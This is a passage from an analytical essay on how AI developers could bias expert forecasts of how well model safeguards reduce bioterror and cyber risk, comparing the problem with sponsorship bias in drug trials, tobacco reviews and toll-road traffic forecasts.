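The two studies may differ partly because of their subjects. Someone who wants to build a virus usually has to order DNA from a company, and the authorities can intervene at that point, whereas a hacker can write code without a supplier's approval. If the biology experts were relying mostly on screening DNA orders, the two studies' results might agree quite well on what model safeguards can do. This is a guess that could be checked against the separate figures for biology.

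If FRI publishes safeguard forecasts from its private research on cybersecurity, readers should again check which measures it combined and what it compared them with.

### The harm and the comparator

Developers often have good reasons to advise on a study's design. They see attempts to misuse their models that nobody else sees, so they know which harms are realistic. Halstead and Righetti ran their second wave partly so that respondents could consider an Anthropic report on cyber misuse of its models. Ignoring such information because it comes from a company would be unreasonable.

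The same company might prefer a survey about a harm that its safeguards handle well. Respondents in the worm survey expected safeguards to work mainly against less skilled attackers, so a survey about attacks by amateurs would make refusals look more effective than one about attacks by governments. The number of skills an attack requires also matters. Halstead and Righetti chose worms partly because one skill, writing elite exploits, is the main obstacle to making them, whereas espionage and attacks on infrastructure require a much wider range of skills. A safeguard that blocks one skill could have a large effect on worms and a very different effect on other attacks, so a result about worms may not hold for cyberattacks in general.

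Halstead and Righetti list what they excluded, including physical damage, state espionage and networks of hijacked computers, and explain that economic damage is easier to measure and depends less on classified information. Such a list is a good sign, but it is a bad sign if a study's press release describes a broader outcome than its questionnaire did.

Including risks that AI doesn't affect always makes its effect look smaller in relative terms, so a developer that wanted its model to seem harmless would prefer a broadly defined outcome. FRI asked about any human-caused epidemic above its death threshold, which seems to include laboratory accidents and state weapons programmes. Refusals would do little about either. In FRI's 50% scenario, the median expert's forecast rose about fourfold. Righetti considered only attacks by individuals or very small groups, and estimated that AI help with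 laboratory work and attack planning would raise the annual risk of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.0%, nearly sevenfold. The two scenarios also differ in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison.

The comparator, meaning what the new safeguard is compared with, can matter even more. The developer is the obvious party to ask about this because it knows what protections it already uses and what it would do if it dropped the new safeguard. As an invented example, suppose the baseline risk is 1% and a company is considering a new safeguard.

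| Comparator | Risk without the new safeguard | Risk with it | Share of added risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights and no safeguards at all | 5% | 2% | 75% |
| The refusals the company already uses | 3% | 2% | 50% |
| A rival's equally capable model is already free to download | 4.8% | 4.6% | 5% |

A seller of closed models would prefer the top row, and a publisher of open-weight models would prefer the bottom row. The bottom row suggests that restrictions achieve almost nothing once a capable rival model is available. A regulator deciding whether to require the new safeguard mostly needs the middle row, or the bottom row if such a rival exists.

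The comparator in the top row is the kind that Halstead and Righetti used. It is clear, easy for a panel to imagine, and suited to a debate about open release. It is little help to a company that already sells closed models with refusals and is deciding whether to add another layer of safeguards. Readers can check whether anybody was seriously considering the situation in the comparator, because if nobody was, the reduction may be accurate but useless for the decision at hand.

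### The safeguard the panel has in mind

Researchers combine measures to limit the number of forecasts each person has to make. Three measures can be present or absent in eight combinations, so asking about all of them under two capability scenarios would require sixteen forecasts from each person. Developers can help choose which combinations to ask about because they know which measures they would introduce together. Some combinations are not worth asking about, such as jailbreak resistance for a model whose weights anyone can alter.

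When a study reports one figure for several measures, a weak measure can get credit for the effect of a strong one. A developer would benefit if a study combined its model's refusals with DNA screening, which the developer doesn't pay for, and described the result as the effect of "safeguards". The easiest check is to look for a question about the developer's measures alone. If there is one, its answer should be at least as prominent as the combined figure. Otherwise, the summary should name every measure each time it gives the combined figure.

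The panel also needs to know how well the safeguard works. FRI's memo refers to AI companies "implementing" measures against jailbreaks, which could mean anything from a filter that hackers defeat in an afternoon to one that nobody has beaten. Two experts who agree on everything about epidemics could still give different forecasts because they pictured different filters.

Assuming that the safeguard works makes a large difference to the result. If the fall from 5% to 2% in the top row of the table above assumes success, but the safeguard has a 70% chance of working and otherwise does nothing, the expected risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.9%. With no change in anyone's view of the danger, the share of added risk removed drops from 75% to just over half.

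The developer's own tests are often the best evidence about that 70%, which is a strong reason to consult the developer. But a question that refers to "effective safeguards" or "robust protections" biases the panel by assuming that the safeguards work. Readers should find the exact wording of the condition and check whether the researchers gave a success rate, with a source, or asked the panel to estimate one. Halstead and Righetti define their release and safeguard policies in an appendix. Their respondents' comments about sophisticated attackers suggest that the respondents didn't assume the safeguards would succeed.

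A study that assumes success can still help in deciding whether to develop a safeguard, because it estimates the most that the safeguard could achieve. It is a mistake to report that maximum as a forecast of what will happen.

### Who answers

Few people understand both advanced AI models and virology, or both AI and exploit writing, and some of them work for developers. A researcher who refused to let companies suggest panellists might end up with a less knowledgeable panel. But a developer will tend to suggest people it knows and respects, who are likely to share some of its views. A company that wants strict rules on open models might suggest people who are worried about misuse, and one that publishes such models might suggest people who are sceptical of that risk.

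Different groups can give very different answers. Under the elite-exploit condition, the worm survey's median expert put the risk nearly three times as high as the median superforecaster did. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, describes a similar pattern in an earlier FRI tournament on threats to humanity, where superforecasters generally gave lower probabilities of biological catastrophe than biological risk experts did. The exception was natural diseases, for which the superforecasters' median was slightly higher, at 1% against 0.85%. FRI had recruited some of the experts through organisations that work on existential risk, so the expert group was probably more worried than a random group of biosecurity specialists would have been.

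In the 2025 biological study, by contrast, the experts and superforecasters gave similar answers about how much AI capabilities would raise the risk. This agreement makes it less likely that the capabilities result depended on which experts FRI invited.

That study recruited experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, an engineering biology consortium, AI-biosecurity workshops and think tanks. Of these, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity presumably take the danger more seriously than most biologists, so it would be useful to see their forecasts separately. The variety of sources is still a strength, because one company or workshop organiser would have found it hard to fill the whole panel with allies.

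Halstead and Righetti warn that the experts they surveyed, who were chosen because they were easy to reach, may not represent cybersecurity experts in general. Some had also commented on drafts of the report, so they had helped shape the argument the survey was based on. This shows how narrow a small expert panel can become without anyone intending it, but it doesn't suggest that a developer interfered.

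Adding two people to a panel of eight can change the result. Suppose the eight experts had answered 5%, 10%, 20%, 38%, 44%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The median is 41%, the same as the real experts' median for a $10 billion worm. If an adviser suggests two more people, who answer 2% and 3%, the median falls to 29%. An adviser who knew roughly what the two people thought could cause this shift even if both answered honestly.

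A careful reader checks whether the researchers fixed their selection rules before collecting names, and how many people declined to take part. If developers' employees took part, the researchers should report the median forecast with and without them. Superforecasters are harder to select for their opinions because their invitations depend on past scores, and Halstead and Righetti don't think the sampling problems they describe apply to that group. But superforecasters usually know less about the subject, so the briefing may influence them more.

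### What the panel reads

The briefing is probably where a developer can most easily influence a study unnoticed. Suppose a developer comments on a draft and asks the researchers to mention that its newest filter blocked 99% of attempted jailbreaks in testing. If the claim is true, leaving it out could make the forecasts worse. But if the 1% that succeeded included the most dangerous requests, the company is unlikely to mention it. The panel could then underestimate the risk even though every sentence in the briefing is accurate.

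The information respondents are shown changes their forecasts. In the survey about the laboratory trial, Parry and colleagues showed respondents the trial's results and each other's predictions. Most then slightly lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and the range of answers narrowed notably. Because respondents saw both, it is hard to say how much of the agreement came from the evidence and how much from seeing other people's predictions.

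Researchers disagree about how much of their own thinking to share with respondents. Halstead and Righetti removed their probability estimates from the worm briefing to avoid anchoring, where people's answers drift towards a number they have just seen. They later decided to share the full report next time, including the estimates. Respondents would then know more, and it would be easier to find out why they disagreed with the report. That's a reasonable change, but seeing the estimates could anchor their answers.

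Righetti's report on bioterrorism shows this drawback. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed his analysis and then gave their own estimates. His central estimate was that AI help would raise the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15% to 1.0%, while theirs was a rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. Expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year to 14,000 in his estimate and to 8,000 in theirs. He describes the two sets of results as mostly matching.

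They may have matched because his evidence was persuasive or because the reviewers had seen his numbers. A simple experiment could separate these explanations by giving half the reviewers the report without the estimates and comparing the two groups. The result would be very noisy with eleven people, but a larger study could tell the explanations apart.

Leaving the numbers out of a briefing doesn't make a panel fully independent either. The worm panel's briefing came from the authors' report, so it gave their account of the threat and its main bottleneck. The panel later agreed with the authors on the rough size of the risk, but this was weaker confirmation than if the panel had started from somebody else's account.

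The best sign for a reader is a published briefing that names its writers and reviewers. Readers can then count how many of its facts come from a developer and check whether anyone outside the company has confirmed them. A good briefing about a safeguard also describes known ways round it, in enough detail for a panellist who knows little about the subject to take them seriously.

### How people give their answers

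A developer's expertise is less obviously useful for choosing the answer format, except that its staff know how precise an estimate a safety decision needs. If a company's policy treats 0.1% and 1% very differently, the survey must let respondents give either answer.

A forecaster might think the baseline risk is 0.1%, the risk with AI is 1% and the risk with safeguards is 0.2%. If the form accepts only whole percentages, these become 0%, 1% and 0%. The forecaster thinks the safeguards remove eight ninths of the added risk, but the recorded answers imply that they remove all of it. Other formats could make safeguards look worse. If a slider is hard to set below 1%, all three answers would end up near 1% and the safeguards would seem to do nothing. The direction of the error depends on the numbers, so readers should check the form and whether the answers cluster at its limits.

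In an FRI test of answer formats, members of the public gave far lower estimates of the risk of human extinction when they answered in odds, with familiar rare events for comparison, than when they gave a percentage. This difference arose without any pressure from a sponsor. FRI also had to correct a wording error in its AI expert panel, which shows that even experienced survey designers make ordinary mistakes.

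The worm survey had a similar problem. Halstead and Righetti wanted to estimate annual risk. One of their methods divides attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and multiplies the chance that a class is able to launch a worm by the chance that someone in it is willing to. If *p* is that product for each class, the chance of at least one attack is one minus the product of all the (1 − *p*) terms. But in the first wave they asked about ability and willingness over three months, so they changed the period to twelve months for the second wave.

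The period matters a lot because an event with a 5% chance every three months has about an 18.5% chance over a year, if the three-month periods are independent. Halstead and Righetti also write that they would now count the attackers in each class separately, because the chance that at least one attacker is willing grows with their number. They found and explained these problems in their own work, which is a good reason to trust the rest of their account.

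The panel also estimated the overall risk directly, in two ways. Under the elite-exploit condition, the median chance of a $10 billion worm roughly tripled, and the median expected damage for the year rose two- to fivefold. The damage figures from the five-class method aren't directly comparable, because they cover only the first major attack. Rough agreement between formats is reassuring, because an accident of wording in one is unlikely to recur in the other. Readers can't make this comparison when a study gives a safeguard's effect in only one format.

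It is hard to infer a developer's influence from one odd choice, because researchers choose awkward comparators and clumsy answer forms on their own, and some of these will happen to suit the funder. Several independent choices that favour the same company are more suspicious, especially if the researchers haven't explained them. Even then, a reader should work out what that company would have wanted before concluding that it influenced the study.

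## Checking what was reported and what was left out

Most people hear about a forecasting study from a summary, which has room for one or two numbers. A developer that comments on a draft can influence which numbers are included, but researchers and journalists also leave out important details when no developer is involved. A missing condition is therefore only weak evidence of interference, though it is still a good reason to correct the claim.

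### From the paper to the headline

The reader starts with the full paper and writes down what its most quoted result depends on: the event and the year, the condition the panel had to assume, the comparator, the group that answered, and how widely its answers varied. The reader then checks the abstract, the summary memo, the press coverage and any developer's citation of the result, in that order, and notes where each item is first left out. The order matters because later writers often work from earlier summaries, and it would be unfair to blame a journalist for omitting a condition that the researchers had already left out of their abstract.

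In the 2025 biological risk study, the median expert's forecast fell from 1.25% to 0.4%. Four accounts of this result, starting with the most detailed, describe the measures differently.

| Account | Measures on AI models | Measures on DNA orders | Risk before the measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's memo, main text | Closed weights required, safeguards against jailbreaks | Major economies require screening | In a chart, for two scenarios |
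| The same memo, key findings | Measures against jailbreaks | A legal requirement to screen | 1.25% |
| FRI's abstract | "LLM safeguards" | Mandatory screening | Missing |
| TIME | Limits on open-weight models, protection against jailbreaks | Screening and customer checks | Missing, though 1.5% appears for a different scenario |

The abstract has the vaguest wording. Its term "LLM safeguards" (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots) could cover almost any measure, including those a developer already uses.

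The memo's key findings also leave out the words "major economies" and give the condition only as "a legal requirement", which a reader could take to mean one country's law. An attacker might get round such a law by ordering from a company abroad. The experts were assuming a requirement in major economies, which is harder to achieve than the key findings suggest.

The key findings give figures for only one of the two influenza scenarios, the 50% one. FRI also writes that both experts and superforecasters expected the measures to reduce the risk substantially, but it then gives only the experts' figures. "Substantially" could be true of both groups even if the superforecasters expected a much smaller reduction.

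Similarly, the memo includes a chart of six of the thirteen AI capabilities the panel considered, but no explanation of how FRI chose them. They may simply have been the easiest to explain. But if the other seven raised the forecasts much less, readers would overestimate how worried the experts were about AI capabilities in general.

### Ranges that don't show disagreement

That chart does have error bars, which FRI labels as 95% confidence intervals for the median. They show how much the median might have moved if FRI had drawn a different sample of similar experts, but readers could easily mistake them for the range of expert opinion.

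The 95% interval for a panel's median can be much narrower than the range of its answers. With 46 answers sorted from lowest to highest, a standard method puts the interval between roughly the 16th answer and the 31st. Fifteen answers can fall below the interval and fifteen above it, together about two thirds of the panel. The interval would be the same whether the fifteen highest answers were 3% or 60%.

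To assess dissent among the experts, readers need the individual answers, or at least the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters). The memo's text gives neither for the safeguard result, nor a confidence interval. FRI reports how many experts specialised in biosecurity, laboratory biology or both, but not what each group forecast. The laboratory-only group had about eight people, so its median would have been unreliable, but it would still be worth knowing if most of them thought the measures useless.

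### What TIME reported

FRI gave the study to TIME before anyone else. The magazine's headline was "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict".

TIME's account was better than FRI's own key findings in some respects. TIME reported that the measures included limits on open-weight models, and it cautioned that very rare events are especially hard to forecast. It also gave the survey dates, December 2024 to February 2025, which aren't in the memo. Details missing from one summary can therefore reappear in a later one, presumably when a journalist has read the paper or spoken to the researchers.

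TIME left out the threshold of 100,000 deaths and wrote "pandemic". Many readers will think of Covid-19, which killed far more people than that.

TIME also wrote that the safeguards could bring the risk of "an AI-enabled pandemic" down to 0.4%. That figure is the risk of *any* human-caused epidemic above the threshold. Since the baseline is 0.3%, the medians imply that AI would add about 0.1 percentage points with the safeguards in place, a quarter of what TIME's wording suggests. The error makes the safeguards look less effective, so a developer would have little reason to ask for it.

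TIME used the word "average" for the median, but most people understand it as the mean, and the two can give very different results. For the invented panel of five in the previous section, the means are 0.39% at baseline, 1.79% with AI, and 0.95% with AI and the measures. The measures therefore remove 60% of the added risk by the means, compared with 89% by the medians. Researchers have good reasons to prefer medians, since one or two very worried people can pull a mean up a long way, but a reader has to know which one they used.

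The headline also depends on an inference. The experts forecast a fivefold increase if AI could match a top team of virologists. They didn't know that Seth Donoughe, a co-author of the study who works at SecureBio, was testing whether AI already could. The tests showed that it could, and TIME concluded that the fivefold increase might already have happened.

That conclusion doesn't quite follow. Most of the panel expected AI to reach this level only after 2030. When asked to suppose that it did so by early 2026, they might have imagined AI advancing surprisingly fast at everything, and some of the extra risk they forecast could come from that broader progress. If they learned that a model had passed this one test, they might raise their forecasts by much less than five times. FRI told TIME that it planned to survey the same experts again to see whether their estimates had risen as they had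 predicted.

Later evidence gives some reason for caution. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how the risk of a human-caused outbreak would change if a repeat of the laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, and they answered that it would double. The condition and the panel were different, so this doesn't refute the 1.5%, but it does show how much a multiplier depends on its condition, which is too long to fit in a headline.

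### When a developer cites the result

A developer might cite a study in its safety policy, the safety report for a new model or a submission to a government. Suppose the developer wrote, "Independent experts found that safeguards like ours return biological risk to normal levels."

Most of the errors in the company's summary could come from honest shortening. "Safeguards" is the abstract's word, but it doesn't show that the measures included closed weights and DNA screening. "Normal" refers to a risk a third above the baseline, and "found" presents a forecast as an observation. The company itself would have added "like ours", which is the phrase that most needs checking, because the experts were judging a set of hypothetical measures across the whole industry, not any company's product.

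A hurried reader of TIME's article could easily conclude that the experts had assessed the safeguards of companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, even though nobody had made a false statement. The article reported that researchers welcomed those companies' efforts to stop their models answering dangerous requests, and it gave the 0.4% figure a few sentences later.

Readers can also check which of a study's results a developer quotes. A company might cite the 0.4% when it launches a closed model and the 1.5% when it argues against open-weight models. Both quotations may be correct, but the company should give readers both numbers each time.

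### The Good Judgment dispute

Summaries can also leave out important doubts when no developer has an obvious interest in the result. On 23 February 2026, FRI published the fifth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. Respondents predicted when AI systems would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, FRI's test of how accurately AI can forecast. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. In a blog post about the survey, FRI called the superforecasters "the most bullish group".

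Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that many of the people who gave early dates thought beating the benchmark wouldn't mean much, and that FRI's blog post left out their reasons, which were in the full report. Many of the questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where a machine gains from more data. The superforecasters' score comes from a single exercise in 2024, and the AI systems now answer different questions. FRI adjusts the scores for difficulty, but each adjustment makes the comparison less certain.

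Another of their reasons was that FRI tests many AI systems every two weeks, so one of them will eventually pass by luck. If fifty systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, and each independently has a 3% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%.

The complaint is fair, but FRI's omission was milder than Good Judgment suggests. The blog post reported the dates correctly and briefly mentioned that people debated the significance of the achievement, but it left out the content of the debate. Good Judgment also quotes a superforecaster who thought the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard for AI", which suggests that at least one person thought beating the benchmark would be a real accomplishment.

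Good Judgment has an interest here too, because it sells forecasts by professional superforecasters to governments, charities and companies. It says that superforecasters are "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI system on one type of question, with scores of 0.40 and 0.59, where lower is better. The AI system's score is about 48% higher, but Good Judgment could equally have said that the superforecasters' score is 32% lower, which sounds less impressive. This doesn't affect its point about the blog post, which anyone can check by comparing the two FRI documents.

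In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched a dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks. FRI wrote in its announcement, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), that the best models "now approach superforecaster levels" of accuracy. This claim about the models' accuracy does not establish whether the February post fairly reported the superforecasters' views. By then FRI also had a product that looks better if AI forecasts well, so readers should apply the same caution to both organisations.

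A study of safeguards could have the same gap. A panel might predict that a developer's filter will pass a standard jailbreak test by 2027, while most of its members think the test is too easy. A summary that gave only the date would make the panel sound confident in the filter.

### Studies that stay private

Readers can compare a summary with the paper only if the paper is public. Some forecasting research is never published, probably including part of FRI's private work on AI and cybersecurity. FRI's chief executive, Josh Rosenberg, has written that FRI shares the details of its influence on decisions mostly with its funders, who then judge how valuable that influence was. The public can't repeat that judgement because it doesn't have most of those details.

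There are good reasons to keep some of this work private. A briefing on cyberattacks might describe a weakness that nobody has fixed yet. A developer might want forecasts about a model it hasn't announced, or about a filter that would stop working if attackers knew how it operated. Government officials may join a panel only if nobody outside will read their answers. If confidential work were banned, companies would probably make the same decisions without any outside forecasts, which would be worse.

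This harms readers, who can't tell whether the published studies are typical. Suppose that a safeguard removes 50% of the risk added by AI, and that ten private studies each estimate this figure with some random error. They get 26%, 35%, 40%, 44%, 48%, 52%, 56%, 60%, 65% and 74%. The average of the ten estimates is exactly 50%, the correct figure.

Now suppose the client allows publication of only the three most favourable results, which average about 66%. Nobody has altered a number, and each paper might pass every check described so far. The three results are also fairly similar, so a reader could easily take them for independent confirmation of a strong effect.

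How far selection shifts the average depends on how many studies there were. The next table shows this shift, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points and that the public always sees the best three studies.

| Studies carried out | Expected average of the three published |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 72% |

With ten studies, selection shifts the published average by about 1.07 standard deviations, so the shift is smaller when the studies are more precise. If each study had four times as many independent respondents and sampling were the only source of error, the standard deviation would halve and the published average would be about 58%. Larger panels don't reduce errors that all ten studies share, such as those caused by a misleading briefing that every panel read.

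People other than the client can also select which results get reported. An institute may publish the results it finds interesting, and journalists will usually write about the alarming ones, which would shift the average reported result the other way. FRI has published results in both directions, including the slightly lowered forecasts that Parry and colleagues reported. That is mildly reassuring about FRI, but it isn't evidence about the studies that stayed private.

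A reader can't correct for selective reporting without knowing how many studies were done. An institute could publish that number and the general subject of each study while keeping the contents secret. Registering studies before they begin would make this information more reliable.

### Who could block publication in drug trials

It is hard to know how often funders control the publication of AI forecasts, because their contracts are private. Medical researchers have been able to check this for drug trials, whose protocols often state what the sponsor may do with the results. A protocol sets out how a trial will run, and an ethics committee reviews it before the trial starts.

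*Constraints on Publication Rights in Industry-Initiated Clinical Trials* (Gøtzsche et al., 2006) compared 44 trial protocols that Danish ethics committees approved in 1994 and 1995 with the papers that followed. Forty of the protocols (91%) constrained the right to publish. In half of the protocols (22), the sponsor owned the data, had to approve the manuscript, or both. None of the published papers disclosed these constraints. In 16 trials the sponsor could also see results as they accumulated, and in another 16 it could stop the trial at any time for any reason. The researchers found similar constraints in a sample of protocols from 2004.

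A larger study, *Agreements between Industry and Academia on Publication Rights* (Kasenda, von Elm and colleagues, 2016), found much the same in other countries. It covered 647 trial protocols from Switzerland, Germany and Canada, approved between 2000 and 2003. Of these, 456 mentioned an agreement about publication, and 393 of the agreements gave an industry partner the right to reject manuscripts or at least review them. Among published trials whose agreements the researchers could read, nearly three quarters of the papers didn't mention the agreement.

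These counts show what sponsors were entitled to do, and a company may hold a veto for years without using it. A right to review a manuscript can be as limited as thirty days to spot errors or file a patent. The trials are also old, and a drug company has far more money at stake in one trial than a developer has in one survey. But the studies do show that a paper's failure to mention the sponsor's rights is poor evidence that the sponsor had none.

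Gøtzsche and colleagues could find out whether funders could delay or stop publication only because ethics committees held the protocols. A contract between a developer and a forecasting institute is normally private, so readers have to ask the institute whether the funder had that power.

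## What other fields show about sponsors and findings

Readers who can't see the contract behind a study can still look at how often sponsored research has favoured its sponsor in fields where this has been studied. A funding effect is an association between who paid for studies and what the studies conclude. Researchers have measured it in thousands of drug trials and in reviews of the harm from tobacco smoke. They have also tested two kinds of prediction made under a conflict of interest: traffic forecasts for toll roads and banks' advice on shares. Unlike most forecasts about AI safeguards, both can be checked against what happened later.

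### Drug and device trials

The most thorough count is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Cochrane's website still gave that version in August 2026. The review includes 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

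Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). They were 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to tell whether sponsorship made a difference there. The review's 2012 version had 48 papers and a ratio of 1.32 for positive outcomes, so the 27 papers added since then changed that ratio only slightly.

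A ratio of 1.27 means that if 60% of independent trials favoured a product, about 76% of sponsored trials would. Roughly one in five of those favourable sponsored results wouldn't have occurred at the independent rate, but the rest would have.

The ratio describes how often results favor the sponsor, not how much each study exaggerates, so nobody can use it to correct a particular number, such as the 0.4% in FRI's biological risk study. Nineteen of the papers looked at the size of treatment effects, but their results varied too much to combine.

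Some studies report odds ratios, which can make a difference look larger than a ratio of percentages would. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) and in 85 of the 106 that also had other funders (80%). The first percentage is 1.15 times the second, but the odds ratio is 2.9, because the odds are 279 to 24 in the first group and 85 to 21 in the second.

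Drug trials are only loosely comparable to forecasts about safeguards. A trial records what happened to patients, which limits how much a sponsor can influence the result. A panel's forecasts have no such limit, so funding could affect them more. However, panel members choose their own numbers, so a sponsor would have to influence them through the questions, the briefing or the selection of members.

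### How well-run trials can favour the sponsor

Lundh and colleagues found that the sponsored trials were no worse than other trials at assigning patients at random, concealing the assignments in advance, following patients up or reporting all their outcomes. The sponsored trials were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who got which treatment.

The choice of comparator is one thing that could make both findings true. Suppose that a new drug helps 50% of patients, and an old drug also helps 50% at its proper dose but only 35% at half that dose. A company gives 200 patients the new drug and 200 the old one. If it uses the old drug's proper dose, it has about a one in forty chance of finding a statistically significant advantage for the new drug. If it uses the half dose, it will find one nearly nine times in ten. Both trials could be randomized, blinded and complete,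 and both would score well on a checklist that doesn't cover whether doctors would prescribe the half dose.

The comparator in a forecasting study can flatter a developer in the same way, however good the panel and briefing are.

According to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lundh and colleagues also mention the framing of questions, the conduct and analysis of studies, selective reporting, and "spin" in the conclusions. They found some evidence of spin, since the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did (a ratio of 0.83).

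Cost-effectiveness studies are the part of medicine most like forecasting, because analysts often have to predict what a drug will cost and how much illness it will prevent over many years. Their assumptions can decide the answer. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews such studies of statins, which lower cholesterol. Every company-sponsored study in the review concluded that the sponsor's statin was good value compared with the alternatives, including competitors' statins. If two companies each conclude that their own drug is better value than the other's for the same patients, at least one is wrong.

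I think this evidence is a better guide to safeguard forecasts than the trials are, because the analysts have much more freedom. But each of these studies evaluates a company's own drug, whereas a forecasting panel often judges a type of safeguard that several developers use.

### Tobacco and sweeteners

The most extreme effect comes from reviews of research on passive smoking. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, by Barnes and Bero, covers 106 reviews, of which 39 concluded that passive smoking isn't harmful. Authors with tobacco industry affiliations wrote 29 of those 39. After adjusting for each article's quality, topic, year and peer review, Barnes and Bero found that the odds of a "not harmful" conclusion were 88.4 times as high when an author had such an affiliation.

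The odds ratio of 88.4 compares odds, not probabilities, so it doesn't mean that affiliated authors were 88 times as likely to reach that conclusion. If 10% of unaffiliated authors would reach it, the ratio implies that about 91% of affiliated authors would. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 16.4 to 476.5, but even the lower bound would imply about 65%.

Someone writing a review decides which studies to trust and how to word the conclusion, so a determined author can reach the wrong answer regardless of the data. Researchers who summarise a forecasting study have some of the same freedom. But tobacco companies ran a long campaign to protect a product that kills people, and it would be unfair to assume that a developer is doing something similar because it paid for a survey.

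Very large ratios can also come from very few studies. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* examined reviews on artificial sweeteners and weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 others, a ratio of about 17 with a confidence interval from 2.3 to 127. If one of the three had come out differently, the ratio would have been 11.5. Leaving out reviews that hadn't disclosed their funding reduced the ratio from about 17 to 7.5.

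Here too, the quality scores didn't distinguish the industry reviews from the others. Three of the four industry reviews had a high risk of bias, as did 20 of the 23 others.

### Small, unclear and reversed effects

The evidence in surgery is mixed. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, a plan for a new review, lists eleven earlier studies of sponsorship in surgical specialties. Five found a significant association with positive results and six didn't. Only two of the eleven had searched for trials systematically, and neither found an association. Most of the others used samples that the researchers had chosen somewhat arbitrarily. These studies may have been too small to detect a modest effect, but they are a good reason not to assume that sponsorship has the same effect in every field.

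*Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* even found larger estimated benefits in independent animal studies than in sponsored ones. The sponsored studies still favoured the drug more often in their conclusions (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 independent studies), though that difference could be due to chance.

One possible reason is that a company uses animal studies to decide whether to pay for expensive human trials, so it loses money if the results are misleading. An academic, by contrast, may find strong results easier to publish. If this is right, a developer that commissions forecasts for its own decisions might get cautious numbers and still describe them favorably in public.

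### Toll-road traffic

When a government lets a private company build a road and collect the tolls, the companies bidding for the contract need forecasts of how many people will use the road. A high forecast lets a bidder offer better terms. An article published by New Mobility Agenda (2009) argues that the bidding process rewards high forecasts, "not accurate ones". A bank that lends money for the project has the opposite interest, since it may not be repaid if too few people drive on the road.

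*Error and optimism bias in toll road traffic forecasts* (Bain, 2009) uses data that Bain compiled at the credit rating agency Standard & Poor's. BITRE (2019), a review by the Australian government's transport research bureau of work up to about 2010, summarises the results. Across 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels, first-year traffic averaged 77% of the forecast, and the average was no higher than 80% in any of the first five years. At an earlier stage of the project, toll roads averaged 76% of their forecasts, while roads that were mostly free to use averaged 96%.

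The difference between toll roads and free roads is what one would expect if bidding pushed forecasts up. But toll-road forecasters also have to estimate how much drivers will pay to save time, and people tend to overstate this in surveys, where they aren't spending real money. Some of the difference would probably exist even if nobody stood to gain from the forecast.

Comparing forecasts commissioned by bidders with those commissioned by lenders for the same roads would be more informative. In a 2002 study for Standard & Poor's, Bain and Wilkins at least separated the banks' forecasts from the rest. On low-risk roads, first-year traffic averaged about 90% of what the banks' forecasters had predicted. That is consistent with lenders getting more cautious forecasts, but low-risk roads are also easier to forecast, so this figure alone isn't enough to tell how much difference the client made.

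Researchers disagree about why these forecasts are too optimistic. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studied 183 road projects, argues that honest technical mistakes should make forecasts too high about as often as too low, and should shrink as methods improve. He thinks the remaining explanations are optimism, where forecasters fool themselves, and "strategic misrepresentation", where they mislead others to get a project approved.

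I don't think the argument rules out technical mistakes. Forecasters who use the same faulty model will all be wrong in the same direction. BITRE points out that many standard models ignore how congestion and fuel prices discourage travel, which makes their forecasts too high. More than two years after Melbourne's EastLink opened, its traffic was about a third below the forecast. The road's owner attributed five to ten percentage points of the shortfall to people and jobs ending up in different places than the forecasters had assumed.

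Bain also listed 21 ways to inflate a forecast, and several have close equivalents in safeguard studies. A traffic forecaster can make competing free roads look slower than they are, much as a researcher can choose an unusually dangerous comparator. A forecaster can also discard inconvenient observations as outliers or design a survey to get the desired answer. Many of these choices would be easy to defend individually.

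Studies with public sponsors can have the same problem. According to PPIAF (2016), a briefing from an infrastructure advisory programme linked to the World Bank, the authority awarding the contract may be the first to use an overly optimistic forecast, and the bidders then follow. Similarly, a government agency that wants to regulate AI, or to avoid regulating it, could have a stake in a forecasting study.

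Toll road forecasts are a close parallel because a client pays for a prediction and may want a particular number. The incentive is probably stronger for toll roads, though, because a bidder can lose the whole contract by forecasting traffic realistically. Bidders' forecasts also usually come from a consultant's model, whereas a forecasting study collects answers from many people who don't work for the client.

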